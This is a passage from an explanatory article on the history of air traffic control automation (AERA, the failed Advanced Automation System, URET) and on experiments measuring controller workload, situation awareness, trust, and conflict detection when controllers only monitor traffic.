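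This plan relied on the stored clearances staying safe for long enough. Aircraft take minutes to clear a busy sector, and a thunderstorm or an emergency descent in that time could make a clearance unsafe. But the existing backup was crude. When the main computer failed, controllers switched to a backup radar picture, tipped their screens flat and used plastic markers called "shrimp boats" to keep track of which aircraft was which. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis thought AERA would probably give better protection because its designers would plan for failure from the start.

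### The rival case for shared control

In the same year, *Scenarios for evolution of air traffic control* (Wesson, 1981), a report for the FAA by the American policy research organisation RAND, argued instead that person and machine should share control. The controller would keep handling traffic with the computer's help instead of managing a computer that handled it.

Shared control and AERA differ most when something fails, because a controller who has been making the decisions is still following the traffic, while someone managing AERA may not be. But shared control would keep the limit on how many aircraft one person can handle, so it would lose some of the staffing savings that made AERA attractive.

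The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reprinted an excerpt from the RAND report in its *Review of the FAA 1982 National Airspace System Plan* (1982). Some experts OTA consulted doubted that people could take part effectively in such a highly automated system or step in when it failed. OTA also noted that the FAA expected substantial savings from automation but had not included the supporting analysis in its plan.

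A fuller OTA assessment, *Technology and the Future Evolution of the ATC System*, described AERA as management by exception, in which the machine handles routine cases and the controller handles the rest. It warned that controllers would struggle to run the system by hand after a failure unless they had adequate automated backup. It also said the design would have to hold their attention and give them enough information to deal quickly with anything unusual.

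The same assessment contained a good argument for AERA. Controllers' mistakes, such as forgetting, inattention and poor coordination, caused about 60 percent of the cases in which aircraft came closer together than the separation minimum. Many of these mistakes came from repetitive work that demands constant vigilance, which suits computers better than people. But watching a computer do that work also demands vigilance. Neither side could settle the matter without testing controllers with a working system.

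### Why the Advanced Automation System collapsed

The FAA's *Advanced Automation Program* (1983) placed AERA near the end of a long series of upgrades. The FAA would first run its old software on new computers, then install new workstations, and then introduce new software that included the AERA 1 conflict probe. The later stages of AERA would follow. The FAA also intended to merge more than 200 control facilities into 23.

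IBM won the development contract in 1988 after a four-year design competition. The project had five segments. The second, the Initial Sector Suite System, would provide new workstations for en-route centres. It would also provide the hardware and software on which later segments would run. AERA belonged to the fifth segment, so any delay to the workstations also delayed AERA.

Eight months into the work, the workstation software was already at least 10 months behind schedule, according to *Air Traffic Control* (1990), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress. By 1994 the delay was about three years, and an FAA task force expected another 20 months, according to *Advanced Automation System* (Li, 1994), GAO testimony to a House subcommittee.

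The estimated cost also rose, from $2.5 billion in 1983 to $4.8 billion in 1988 and as much as $7.6 billion in 1994, according to later GAO testimony (Dillingham 1998, *Air Traffic Control*). Over the same period, the expected completion date moved from 1996 to as late as 2003.

Li gave three main causes: the FAA and IBM had made an overly ambitious plan, the FAA had supervised IBM poorly, and the FAA had been slow to settle what it wanted. For example, the FAA could not decide on the format of the electronic strips that would replace the paper ones on which controllers note each flight's details. Li rejected the explanations, offered by some people, that a shortage of money or federal purchasing rules were to blame. Congress had provided about $2.6 billion of the $2.9 billion requested.

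The job was hard partly because key systems could be out of action for only about 3 seconds a year, whereas the requirement for the existing equipment allowed 2 hours. IBM tried to achieve this with a very complicated software design. *Advance Automation System* (1998), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that IBM had to rewrite each line of the workstation software once on average. In March 1994 the software still had almost 2,100 open problem reports, and IBM rated roughly 800 of them as high priority or worse.

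The FAA broke up the project in mid-1994. It scaled back the en-route workstations and cancelled both the segment for approach control and the fifth segment, which would have included AERA. By then it had spent about $2.6 billion. Dillingham calculated that later projects could use about $1.1 billion worth of the work and that the other $1.5 billion was wasted.

In the memoir *AERA 3 and the NAS Plan*, former MITRE engineer Nelson (2024) blames Congress for the cancellation, while the GAO and the Inspector General describe it as the FAA's decision. Nelson worked on AERA's final stage and regrets its loss, so the account is not neutral, but it adds a financial reason that the auditors did not stress. MITRE found that the project's benefits easily exceeded its costs, but most of them would go to airlines and other airspace users. The FAA would pay for the system and see no overall savings in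 its own budget. New equipment would cost more to maintain, and moving controllers into larger facilities would raise their pay, because pay depended on how much traffic a facility handled.

### Did it fail because controllers cannot supervise automation?

AERA's cancellation is weak evidence of the limits of automation. It also does little to support the sensible advice Domogala draws from AERA, that any such automation project must consider the human role, including how people keep their skills for emergencies.

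The segment that caused most of the trouble consisted of screens, consoles, networks and their software. As first planned, it would have left decisions about conflicts to controllers. The FAA expected AERA to cost about $240 million, only 4 percent of the $5.9 billion it estimated for the whole project in late 1993, and had committed just over $30 million to it. In April 1994, weeks before the project's breakup, the FAA still planned to start introducing the fully automated version in 2000. None of the auditors' explanations involved controllers who had tried to supervise AERA and failed.

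Later projects also suggest that software and management were the causes. In 2002 the FAA ordered ERAM, another replacement for its en-route computers. ERAM left the decisions to controllers, yet AIN's *Eram Development Is Reminiscent of Failed AAS Program* reported that its completion date had slipped by four years and that the FAA needed at least another $330 million. The scaled-back workstations from the old project, which did much the same job as the equipment they replaced, were on schedule and within budget in early 1998. The amount of difficult new software seems to explain these results better than the level of automation does.

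It is unknown whether AERA 3 would have worked, because neither the 1981 claim of feasibility nor the doubts about supervision were tested. Nelson wanted controllers to supervise the automation and thought MITRE had persuaded some of them that it would be a better job. But the team had no prototype detailed enough to develop the idea, and the 1994 breakup ended any chance of a demonstration.

Controllers' limited ability to take over from the computer may still have contributed indirectly to the cancellation. If they can't handle the full traffic by hand, the computer must almost never fail. OTA had predicted that safety would depend more on the system's design and less on people compensating for its faults. The 3-second limit was an extreme version of this reliability requirement, and it helped make the software unmanageable. The auditors did not trace the limit to AERA, though, and the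 plan to concentrate so much traffic in 23 facilities was another reason to want very reliable computers.

The final stage, AERA 3, also had a weak economic case. Li reported that the version of AERA planned for 1999 could give airlines the same benefits as the fully automated version planned for 2000. The main remaining reason to remove controllers from routine decisions was to save on staff, and MITRE had found no clear saving. Even if IBM had delivered on time, the FAA might reasonably have stopped before AERA 3.

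Concern about supervision continued after the cancellation. In its 1998 report, a National Academies panel convened at the FAA's request considered whether automation could marginalise controllers and leave them unable to provide backup. Researchers could test this only by building such a system and having controllers use it, as NASA later did with its own ground-based system.

### From AERA to URET

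The conflict probe survived because it could be useful without the rest of AERA. Goldmuntz and Kefaliotis had suggested in 1981 that the FAA could introduce parts of the system early, with controllers keeping the final authority to issue clearances. Shortly before the breakup, the FAA returned to this approach and planned an "early AERA" that would at first only detect conflicts. After 1994 the work continued under the name Initial Conflict Probe.

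MITRE's version became known as URET, the User Request Evaluation Tool. When a crew asked for a new route or altitude, the controller could check the request for conflicts with URET before granting it. URET also warned of conflicts on the paths aircraft were already following. It did not choose a solution or send a clearance, so it stayed close to what Lipps and Swedish had described for package 1.01. The FAA later built these functions into ERAM, where they provide the red and yellow alerts American controllers see today. When Nelson retired from the FAA in 2011, a version of the probe was the only AERA function Nelson knew to be in service.

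## How do trials measure workload, situation awareness, trust and acceptance?

The dispute over AERA was largely about whether a person managing the computer would still follow the traffic well enough to take over. A simulator can record every loss of separation but not what a controller has noticed, so researchers question controllers, test them or attach sensors to them. These methods often give different results, so a trial's conclusion can depend on which one the researchers chose.

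| Instrument | What the controller does | When | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATWIT (Air Traffic Workload Input Technique) | Rates current workload | During the run, often every 5 minutes | 1 to 10 |
| ISA (Instantaneous Self-Assessment) | Rates current workload | During the run, often every 2 minutes | 1 to 5 |
| NASA-TLX (Task Load Index) | Rates six aspects of workload | After the run | A line from low to high for each |
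| SAGAT (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique) | Answers questions from memory | While the simulation is frozen | Right or wrong |
| SPAM (Situation Present Assessment Method) | Answers questions with the screen in view | During the run, by telephone | Seconds to a correct answer |
| SART (Situational Awareness Rating Technique) | Rates demand, spare attention and understanding | Usually after the run | 1 to 7 for each |
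| SASHA (Situation Awareness for SHAPE) | Answers an expert's questions, or a questionnaire | During or after the run | Expert's rating or self-rating |
| SATI (SHAPE Automation Trust Index) | Rates trust in the tools | Before and after runs | 0 to 100 percent, plus detailed ratings |
| CARS (Controller Acceptance Rating Scale) | Judges whether the system is good enough to use | After the run | 1 to 10 |

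SHAPE was a project on automation at Eurocontrol, the intergovernmental body that supports air traffic management in Europe.

### Workload

Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, tested a way of measuring workload on ten controllers in one-hour simulations. AERA's planners were then proposing to predict workload to help with staffing. The method became ATWIT, and Willems and Truitt (1999), in *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, used it with 16 controllers from 12 American centres. A tone sounded every five minutes, and the controller had 20 seconds to rate their workload by pressing a number from 1 to 10. If they missed the deadline, the software entered a 10. That makes sense for a controller who is too busy to respond, but one who forgot would get the same score.

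Each controller worked four half-hour scenarios, controlling traffic in two and only monitoring it in the other two, with one moderate and one heavy traffic scenario in each pair. ATWIT workload ratings rose with traffic and were higher when the controllers were in control. The busiest scenario averaged only about 6, although the expert who helped design it had expected a high workload. Willems and Truitt suggest that controllers underestimate their workload because of a "can do" attitude, or that the invented airspace was too simple. ATWIT is therefore better for comparing conditions than for measuring how close a controller is to overload.

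ISA works in much the same way, but its lowest score means the controller is under-used. This is useful in trials of automation, where too little work may be as much of a problem as too much.

After a run, the participant rates six aspects of workload on NASA-TLX: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The separate ratings are meant to show where the workload comes from, for example whether a tool saved the controller thinking or only typing. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, found that controllers hardly distinguished between most of these aspects. Their ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell exactly together. A single rating after half an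 hour can also hide a two-minute peak, which may be when the controller was most likely to make a mistake.

### Situation awareness

Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, reviewed nine instruments for Eurocontrol. The best known was SAGAT, in which researchers freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and question the controller. The controller always starts by marking every aircraft's position on an empty map. Further questions test whether the controller understands the situation and can predict what will happen next. An unanswered question counts as wrong.

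SAGAT tests knowledge instead of asking for an opinion, but it interrupts the work and depends on memory. Controllers don't need to memorise a call sign that is always on screen. The scoring also weights every aircraft equally, so forgetting a flight that needs no attention loses a controller as many points as forgetting one in a conflict.

Durso's group developed SPAM to avoid the freeze and the memory test. The simulation keeps running with everything in view while a researcher telephones the controller to ask, for example, which of two aircraft is lower or which will reach a certain point first. The time taken to pick up the phone indicates workload. The time from the question to a correct answer indicates situation awareness, on the reasoning that good awareness includes knowing where to look. But a controller may also answer slowly because the traffic needs attention at that moment,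 and timing the pick-up separately only partly solves this problem.

SART relies on self-rating. The person rates the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation, each from 1 to 7. Researchers often combine the three:

Situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The lowest possible score is 1 − (7 − 1) = −5, and the highest is 7 − (1 − 7) = 13. A controller who is handling a busy sector and understands it well might report an understanding of 6, a demand of 5 and a supply of 4, which gives 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. A controller who is watching a computer do the work might report an understanding of 4, a demand of 1 and a supply of 7, which gives 4 − (1 − 7) = 10.

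The idle controller scores twice as high despite understanding less, because lower understanding takes 2 points off the score while low demand and plentiful spare attention add 7. This is a serious flaw in trials of automation, because a tool that only reduced workload would seem to improve situation awareness.

SART's developers did not design it to produce a single score, as Jeannot and colleagues point out, and later evidence supports keeping the ratings separate. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ratings by licensed control-room operators, in which demand and supply grouped with the NASA-TLX workload ratings but understanding did not. In the paper's own experiment, 18 students and research staff watched for hazards around a simulated driverless car or drone. Overall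 SART scores were lower for the drone. The separate ratings showed higher demand and lower understanding, and a reduced supply of attention did not explain the difference.

Even the rating for understanding has a limit, because people can't take into account what they have failed to notice.

Jeannot and colleagues recommended neither SAGAT nor SART for Eurocontrol's purposes and designed SASHA instead. They started from what controllers said about their work. One instructor defined situation awareness as "what you need to know not to be surprised".

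In the version used during a run, an experienced controller watches a copy of the participant's screen and makes up questions as the traffic develops. Prepared questions often fail in a simulation of several sectors, because a controller who changes an aircraft's altitude can remove a conflict scripted for the next sector. The expert asks at most one question every five minutes, mainly about the future. Some questions concern the automation, such as which of two conflicts shown by a tool is more critical. The expert then rates how important the question was, how accurate the answer was, and whether the answer came too slowly or suspiciously fast. This keeps the questions relevant, but two experts might ask different ones, which makes runs harder to compare.

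The other version is a ten-item questionnaire that controllers complete at the end of a run. It covers warning signs that controllers recognise, such as being surprised or forgetting to transfer an aircraft to the next sector. One instructor expected controllers to deny having been surprised.

Jeannot and colleagues scored SASHA against the existing instruments on criteria such as cost, intrusiveness and suitability for simulations of several sectors. The two versions of SASHA got 12.5 and 11 points out of 15, SPAM got 9, SAGAT 6.5 and SART 6. The team had designed SASHA with these needs in mind, so its high scores are unsurprising and are little evidence of its accuracy. Nobody had yet validated either version in a real-time simulation.

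### Do the instruments agree?

Durso and colleagues compared SART, SAGAT and SPAM by having 12 air traffic control instructors use each of them in a different half-hour scenario. An expert marked each instructor's performance on the standard training form and counted the control actions still needed at the end to move the flights out of the sector, where fewer actions meant more efficient control. The two performance measures were almost unrelated.

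The table shows how much of the variation in performance each instrument explained, alone or combined with a NASA-TLX workload rating.

| Instrument | Expert's marks | Remaining actions |
|---|---|---|
| SART | 35% | 27% |
| SAGAT | 14% | 74% |
| SPAM | 53% | 13% |

SPAM was the best predictor of the expert's marks and SAGAT was by far the best predictor of efficiency. These results could change considerably in another group, because the study had only 12 participants and the analysis selected the most useful predictors from a larger set.

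Instructors who correctly answered more of SAGAT's questions about the future left fewer actions undone, but those who correctly answered more about the present left more. The four instructors who did well only on the present had an average of 24 actions remaining, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future. Durso and colleagues suggest that attention to the present can leave less attention for planning. If so, a SAGAT score that mixes both kinds of question could go up while efficiency goes down. SART had a similar problem, because instructors who claimed a better understanding also left more actions undone.

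In other scenarios the researchers planted errors, such as a pilot reading back an instruction wrongly. Instructors working alone caught only half of them, and none of the three measures (SART, SAGAT and SPAM) predicted who would catch more. This casts doubt on using these scores to judge whether a controller could supervise a computer.

Willems and Truitt found a disagreement between measures that matters even more for automation. When controllers only monitored heavy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer SPAM questions about the present as in the other conditions, though they were no slower on questions about the future. The controllers did not think their situation awareness had suffered, and they rated their workload lower than when they were in control. Anyone relying on questionnaires alone would have concluded that monitoring made the job easier without reducing situation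 awareness.

None of these instruments should be treated as the standard for the others. Jeannot and colleagues cite an American simulation from 2000 in which SAGAT did no better than SART or a technique similar to SPAM, and SART did not detect a change in the controllers' display. Using a knowledge test alongside a self-rating at least shows when people are less aware than they believe.

### Stated trust and observed reliance

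In *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) define trust as how willing someone is to act on a computer tool's information, advice or decisions. They developed a questionnaire called SATI to measure it. Controllers mark their overall trust on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, then rate qualities such as the tool's reliability, its accuracy and how well they understand it. They also rate their trust in colleagues and pilots.

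Goillau and colleagues tried SATI on 24 controllers at Eurocontrol's experimental centre in late 2000. The controllers filled it in, but many found the idea of 57 percent trust meaningless. In the larger group, 78 percent agreed that they either trusted automation or did not, and the same share said they had various degrees of confidence in it. For these controllers, trusting a tool meant being willing to use it, while confidence depended on the situation. The team proposed a yes-or-no question about trust and a separate scale for confidence.

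An average trust score can also hide the failure that matters most. The controllers said they could still trust a tool that missed a complex conflict, but would lose trust if it missed a simple head-on one. Just over half named a minimum reliability for using a tool, ranging from 99.95 to 100 percent. The psychologist Neville Moray, who commented on the work, suggested asking the controllers how many failures they had experienced in the past month, to see whether such figures reflected experience or wishful thinking.

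Researchers can measure reliance, or what controllers do with a tool, by recording whether they open it, how often they follow its advice and how long they take to respond. But these records don't measure trust directly. In one of the Eurocontrol simulations, some controllers ignored the conflict detection tool because they thought it unreliable, and others because they didn't find it useful. Goillau and colleagues had hoped to compare SATI scores with behaviour, but one simulation had too few controllers and the other had too many technical faults. It therefore remained unknown whether the scores predicted what controllers would do.

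Reliance is harder to observe when the software sends clearances without waiting for approval, because the record looks the same whether the controller checked a clearance and agreed or never looked at it. Researchers can address this by deliberately including some bad clearances. A controller who relies on the tool to the right degree will let the good ones through and stop the bad ones. Researchers can't establish this from a high trust score or a high acceptance rate.

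More trust is not always better, either. In the studies of industrial automation that Goillau and colleagues reviewed, people checked a system less often if it was reliable and they trusted it. Checking less often is a sensible way to save effort as long as the system doesn't fail.

People may also rely on a tool in a simulator that they would refuse to use with passengers on board. One controller said that after a real accident, a judge would ask why they had used a tool they didn't trust. Moray, however, had seen British military controllers work the same way in the simulator as with real aircraft.

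### Acceptance

American researchers adapted CARS from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. The controller first answers a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the system is safe, whether it allows adequate performance with a tolerable workload, and whether it is satisfactory without improvement. The answers narrow the choice to part of a ten-point scale, from which the controller picks a number. A score of 1 means the system is unsafe, and 10 means it needs no improvement.

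The order of the questions prevents controllers from giving an unsafe system a good score because its display is pleasant, but only if they recognise that the system is unsafe. Controllers in NASA's 2012 trial rated the most automated condition as highly acceptable, although Mercer and colleagues report that losses of separation occurred during the trial. A middling score is also hard to interpret without an interview, because the controller might dislike the screen, the division of work or the particular airspace. Controllers who tried SATI proposed a more direct question, "Would you work live traffic with these tools?"

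### Eye tracking and brain signals

Sensors could in principle track a controller's state continuously, without the controller having to answer questions. Willems and Truitt recorded eye movements and found that basic measures, such as the number of blinks and how long the eyes rested on one spot, changed little overall between conditions. But the order in which controllers looked at things became less predictable in heavy traffic, especially when they were in control. This could mean that they were losing a systematic scan or that they were adapting well to events, and the eye data alone can't show which. Looking at an aircraft also doesn't prove that a controller has understood what it is about to do.

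More recent work combines several signals. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) fitted 31 volunteers with six kinds of sensor, including eye tracking and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The volunteers, who were not controllers, spent 24 minutes on simulated flying tasks, which were paused 12 times to ask 18 yes-or-no questions. The researchers then tested whether a statistical model could predict the scores from the signals.

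The researchers tested the model on data it had not seen. On their measure, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The model reached 0.36 for the total score, 0.26 for questions about what would happen next, 0.14 for questions about what was on the screen and 0.00 for questions about what the situation meant. Smith and colleagues still see some useful information in the last result, because models trained on shuffled scores did worse, but the model would be no use for warning that a controller had misunderstood the traffic. EEG and eye tracking contributed most to predicting the total score, and a smaller set of sensors worked about as well as all six.

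The questions may have limited these results. Each pause included only six questions of each type, and someone guessing would get three right on average, so the scores vary a lot by chance. The model was also trained on scores from a freeze test much like SAGAT. Better sensors might help it predict those scores more accurately, but its predictions would still reflect the test's weaknesses, including its dependence on memory.

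## Does a controller who only watches still see conflicts?

In the most direct experiment on this question, controllers found about as many conflicts when they only watched the traffic as when they handled it, but in busy traffic they found conflicts almost two minutes later when only watching. Other experiments suggest that controllers who only watch also know less about the traffic, but their results are mixed on whether watching is less work.

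The experiments date from 1993 to 2001. Most were a response to free flight, an American proposal of the mid-1990s in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep themselves apart while the controller stood by. The controllers were therefore usually watching pilots rather than a computer, which limits how far the results apply to automation. In 2022 CANSO, the association of air navigation service providers, was still asking in *Monitoring* whether pushing controllers into a monitoring role was "the way to go".

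### A delay of two minutes

Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, had certified controllers work under four conditions, controlling or monitoring either moderate traffic (an average of 11 aircraft) or heavy traffic (an average of 17). The researchers planted potential conflicts in every scenario. When controlling, participants had to find each conflict and issue a clearance to resolve it. When monitoring, they only clicked a button when they saw one. Both roles used the same underlying traffic, but the researchers rotated the sector boundaries and routes and changed the call signs so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

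The controllers missed 65 percent of the conflicts in heavy traffic and 15 percent in moderate traffic, and the miss rate did not differ significantly between controlling and monitoring. But they noticed conflicts later when monitoring, giving an average of 197 seconds' notice compared with 251 seconds when controlling. All of that difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors were 118 seconds slower. In that time, the two airliners in the earlier example, closing at about 11 nautical miles a minute, would get about 22 nautical miles nearer to each other.

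It is unclear how many controllers took part. The paper's abstract gives 18, but the detailed figures come from an unsigned summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, which gives 14. The miss rates fit 14 better, because they work out to whole numbers of missed conflicts if 14 controllers each faced 16 conflicts at each traffic level. Perhaps 18 took part but the analysis covered only 14.

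No control centre could operate with a miss rate of 65 percent, so the figure is also a reason to doubt the test itself. The controllers were not used to aircraft flying outside the normal airways, and Metzger and Parasuraman accept that practice might reduce the delay. Some military controllers already have experience of such traffic. If the times come only from conflicts that the controllers found, the result for heavy traffic is based on about a third of the conflicts.

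Metzger and Parasuraman concluded that authority should stay with a controller who is actively handling the traffic, helped by tools that detect and resolve conflicts. They reasoned that dense traffic leaves the least time to recover from an emergency, and it is also where controllers who only monitored were slowest to detect conflicts. That is a good argument against leaving a controller to watch unaided. But the experiment did not compare different tools, so it can't show whether an alert would have removed the delay. Maastricht's software marks a missed conflict at least four minutes before the predicted loss of separation, earlier than the monitoring controllers detected conflicts on average. With such a tool, the delay would matter mostly for conflicts that the software also missed.

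### What watchers know about the traffic

Rantanen (1993), in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control on Air Traffic Controller Dynamic Memory*, tested how well 21 air traffic control students remembered simulated traffic around Daytona Beach airport. In the manual scenario, the students directed arriving and departing aircraft themselves. In the automated one, the aircraft followed published routes on their own and the students watched for deviations. After about 20 minutes, Rantanen paused the simulation, had the students turn away from the screens, and asked them to draw the traffic on a paper map and then predict where each aircraft would be two minutes later.

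| Share of aircraft recalled correctly | After controlling | After watching |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, within 10 degrees | 20% | 10% |
| Position, altitude, heading and speed combined | 37% | 31% |

Only these two differences were significant. The students recalled position, altitude and speed about equally well in both scenarios, and their predictions were no better after controlling. That last result disappointed Rantanen, who thought a good mental picture was valuable mainly because it let a controller predict what would happen. Four professional controllers who tried the scenarios showed no significant difference, but four people are too few to settle the question. Rantanen judged the evidence insufficient to accept or reject the idea that controlling helps memory. The task may have been too hard, because about ten aircraft were on the screen and the students had to write down up to eight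 details for each.

In Willems and Truitt's FAA experiment, 16 controllers had to match aircraft labels to the unlabelled symbols on the screen after each scenario. They matched more of them correctly after controlling than after monitoring, in both moderate and heavy traffic. Metzger and Parasuraman found a weaker effect. Their controllers recalled 17 percent of altitudes after controlling and 6 percent after monitoring, but the difference was only marginally significant. In both roles, they recalled less than 30 percent of horizontal positions.

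The SPAM result, which did not depend on memory, is the stronger evidence. Willems and Truitt's monitors answered half as fast in heavy traffic. But this result is less certain than it looks, because each controller answered three questions about the present in each scenario, and Willems and Truitt appear to have analysed the 48 answers as if they came from 48 people. Their experiment also did not test whether monitors would notice a conflict.

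Controllers' reduced knowledge of the current traffic is the most consistent finding because it appears in some form in all three experiments, while the two-minute delay in spotting conflicts appears in only one.

### When pilots stop asking permission

The FAA also tested what happens when aircraft become harder to predict. In *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* by Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997), ten controllers from the Jacksonville centre worked a simulation of one of their own sectors. Storms and turbulence moved through it, giving pilots a reason to change course or altitude 13 to 18 times in each scenario. The controllers worked under four sets of rules:

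- Aircraft followed the normal routes, and pilots asked before deviating.
- Aircraft flew direct routes, but pilots still asked.
- Aircraft flew direct routes, and pilots announced deviations as they began them.
- Aircraft flew direct routes, and pilots deviated without saying anything.

Each set of rules had 20 runs. Seven losses of separation occurred in the runs where pilots deviated unannounced, compared with six in the other 60 runs combined. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). If the rules had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time. With so few losses, this result is a reason for concern but not proof of a danger.

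The researchers also gave the controllers the SAGAT freeze test four times per run. When pilots could deviate without permission, controllers could place fewer aircraft on the map. Under all three sets of direct-route rules, they were less able to say which sector an aircraft would enter next. Supervisors from Jacksonville who watched the runs gave the controllers lower marks when pilots could deviate freely. The controllers noticed no change in their own performance, and their self-ratings had almost no correlation with the supervisors' ratings.

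Passive monitoring can't account for all of this. When aircraft flew direct routes but pilots still had to ask permission, controllers kept their normal authority, yet they already reported more workload and knew less about where flights were going. Losing the familiar routes was enough to cause some of the trouble. Controllers also weren't very passive under the freer rules, since they issued about as many altitude and heading changes as before. Endsley and colleagues thought that less predictable traffic best explained both the extra workload and the lower awareness.

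### Is watching less work?

The main attraction of monitoring is that it should free up the controller's time and attention. The experiments do not agree that it does.

| Experiment | What the watcher had to follow | Workload compared with controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Willems and Truitt | A recording of traffic that an expert had already kept apart | Lower |
| Rantanen | Aircraft flying published routes by themselves | Equally high for most students |
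| Metzger and Parasuraman | Free-flight traffic with planted conflicts | No significant difference |
| Endsley and colleagues | Aircraft deviating with or without notice | Higher in ratings after the run, not significantly different during it |

Workload fell only when the monitoring controllers had no problems to catch. In Willems and Truitt's study, they could not speak to the aircraft and did not need to, because the expert had already solved every problem. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that in their experiment, the effort controllers saved by not resolving conflicts went into the harder job of watching for them.

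Research at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, was more favourable to free flight on workload than the American research. Hilburn and Pekela (1999), in *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*, summarised four experiments, three with computer-generated traffic and simulated pilot responses and one that linked controllers to pilots in real time. Workload seemed to depend more on the amount of traffic than on whether it was in free flight, which suggests that free flight need not overload controllers. But the results on monitoring were much the same as the American ones. Controllers struggled to monitor free-flight traffic, and the Dutch team thought this might point to a fundamental difficulty in moving them into the new role. Hilburn and Pekela suggested that better displays might help.

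### Three explanations

One explanation is that people remember what they do better than what they watch. Rantanen cites laboratory experiments in which people who expected to carry out instructions remembered them better than people who expected only to recite them. A controller who turns an aircraft must choose a heading and say it aloud, which might be why heading was the only detail Rantanen's students recalled better after controlling. But they also assigned altitudes and speeds, and recalled those no better. Willems and Truitt, however, describe studies from the early 1990s in which controllers worked without the paper strips they normally wrote on. Doing less did not harm their thinking, and sometimes seemed to help by lowering their workload.

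Making a plan may matter more than issuing the instruction. Willems and Truitt point out that the controllers who only monitored had little reason to plan, because they knew that pilots would follow their plans only by chance. If so, a supervisor who planned how to resolve each conflict before looking at the computer's solution might remember the traffic quite well, but would lose much of the saving in workload.

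The results fit poorly with another explanation, the most familiar worry about monitoring, which is that attention fades when little happens. Willems and Truitt note that this decline usually takes a long time to appear, such as two hours, although some research has found it sooner. Their own scenarios lasted 30 minutes. Their study and Metzger and Parasuraman's also both found the clearest drawbacks of monitoring in heavy traffic, when the controllers had plenty to look at. Fading attention could still be a serious problem on a quiet night shift, but these experiments hardly tested for it.

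The best explanation is that a monitor doesn't know what others intend to do. A controller who has just cleared a flight to 34,000 feet knows that it will stop there. A monitor who sees the same flight climbing has to work out whether it will stop, and has to do this for every aircraft that might matter. This would explain why the disadvantage of monitoring grows with traffic. Some of Endsley's controllers began asking pilots about their intentions as soon as the aircraft entered the sector. Rantanen also cites a 1971 finding that controllers felt an aircraft they were controlling added less to their workload than one they were only tracking on radar.

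### Stepping in too early or too late

A controller who is only watching and notices a possible conflict must still decide whether to intervene. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this decision in management by exception, the arrangement OTA had seen in AERA. They distinguish a problem in the traffic from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is responsible is not handling the problem well. Two aircraft on converging paths are a problem, but they become an exception only if the controller judges that the crews or the computer are unlikely to separate them in time.

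Dekker and Woods showed four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher a radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic flying under the proposed rules for free flight. One aircraft had just reported that it was starting to climb when its radio and altitude reporting failed. Its last known altitude was 33,000 feet, but it could have since climbed to 37,000. Nobody could tell whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base.

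The group worked through several responses and found a problem with each:

- Taking control of all the incoming aircraft would be "a mad scramble" and might space them further apart than necessary.
- Asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres would flood the controller with messages during an emergency.
- Taking control of only the leading aircraft might push them towards others that were still choosing their own paths.
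- Warning the incoming crews would not help much, because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

One controller eventually asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming crews could see the aircraft better on their own collision avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods describe the result as a double bind. A controller who steps in early doesn't know which aircraft will be affected, so they have to restrict many of them and can't easily justify it. A controller who waits will know more, but by then the situation is getting worse and they may have time to deal with only a few aircraft. Experience may not teach controllers when to step in, because an early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was needed. After a close call they may step in sooner, then gradually go back to waiting.

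An automatic alarm doesn't remove this dilemma, because someone still has to choose when it sounds, as with Maastricht's adjustable warning time. An early alarm will flag conflicts that would have disappeared without intervention, while a late one leaves less time to act. Dekker and Woods would prefer software that shows when it is having increasing difficulty, so the controller can look into the problem before the software can no longer handle it. Europe's Master Plan calls for something similar at level 4.

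The dilemma is persuasive, since evidence builds up as the available time runs out. The study is weaker evidence of how often a controller would face it, because the radar picture was static, the group had no firm time limit, and Dekker and Woods chose an incident meant to expose weaknesses. They also say that training cannot remove the dilemma, but they did not test this by training anyone. A controller with good procedures for radio failure might handle this case fairly easily.

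### Would a computer be easier to watch than pilots?

Metzger and Parasuraman treated monitoring free flight as equivalent to supervising a highly automated system, because in both cases the controller has lost the authority to decide. They did not test that assumption, and there is good reason to doubt it. A computer that resolves conflicts already has a plan for each flight, so it could display where an aircraft will level off and why. The supervisor would then have to guess much less. Endsley and colleagues recommended similar displays for free flight, using data link to show what aircraft were going to do.

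Rantanen's automated scenario comes closest to such a system, because every aircraft followed a route that the students knew. It also produced some of the weakest effects of watching, as one would expect if predictability matters more than authority. But most participants were students, and the difficulty of the memory test could have hidden a larger effect. The professionals who tried the scenario had to restrain themselves from taking control, so they may have followed the traffic more closely than someone who had supervised the same system for years.

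In other respects, supervising a good computer would be harder than what these controllers did. The controllers who monitored in Metzger and Parasuraman's study met conflicts in every scenario and only had to click a button. A supervisor might go weeks without seeing the computer make a mistake, and would then have to notice one, find a solution and send it to the crew in time.

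## What did NASA find when a ground computer resolved the conflicts?

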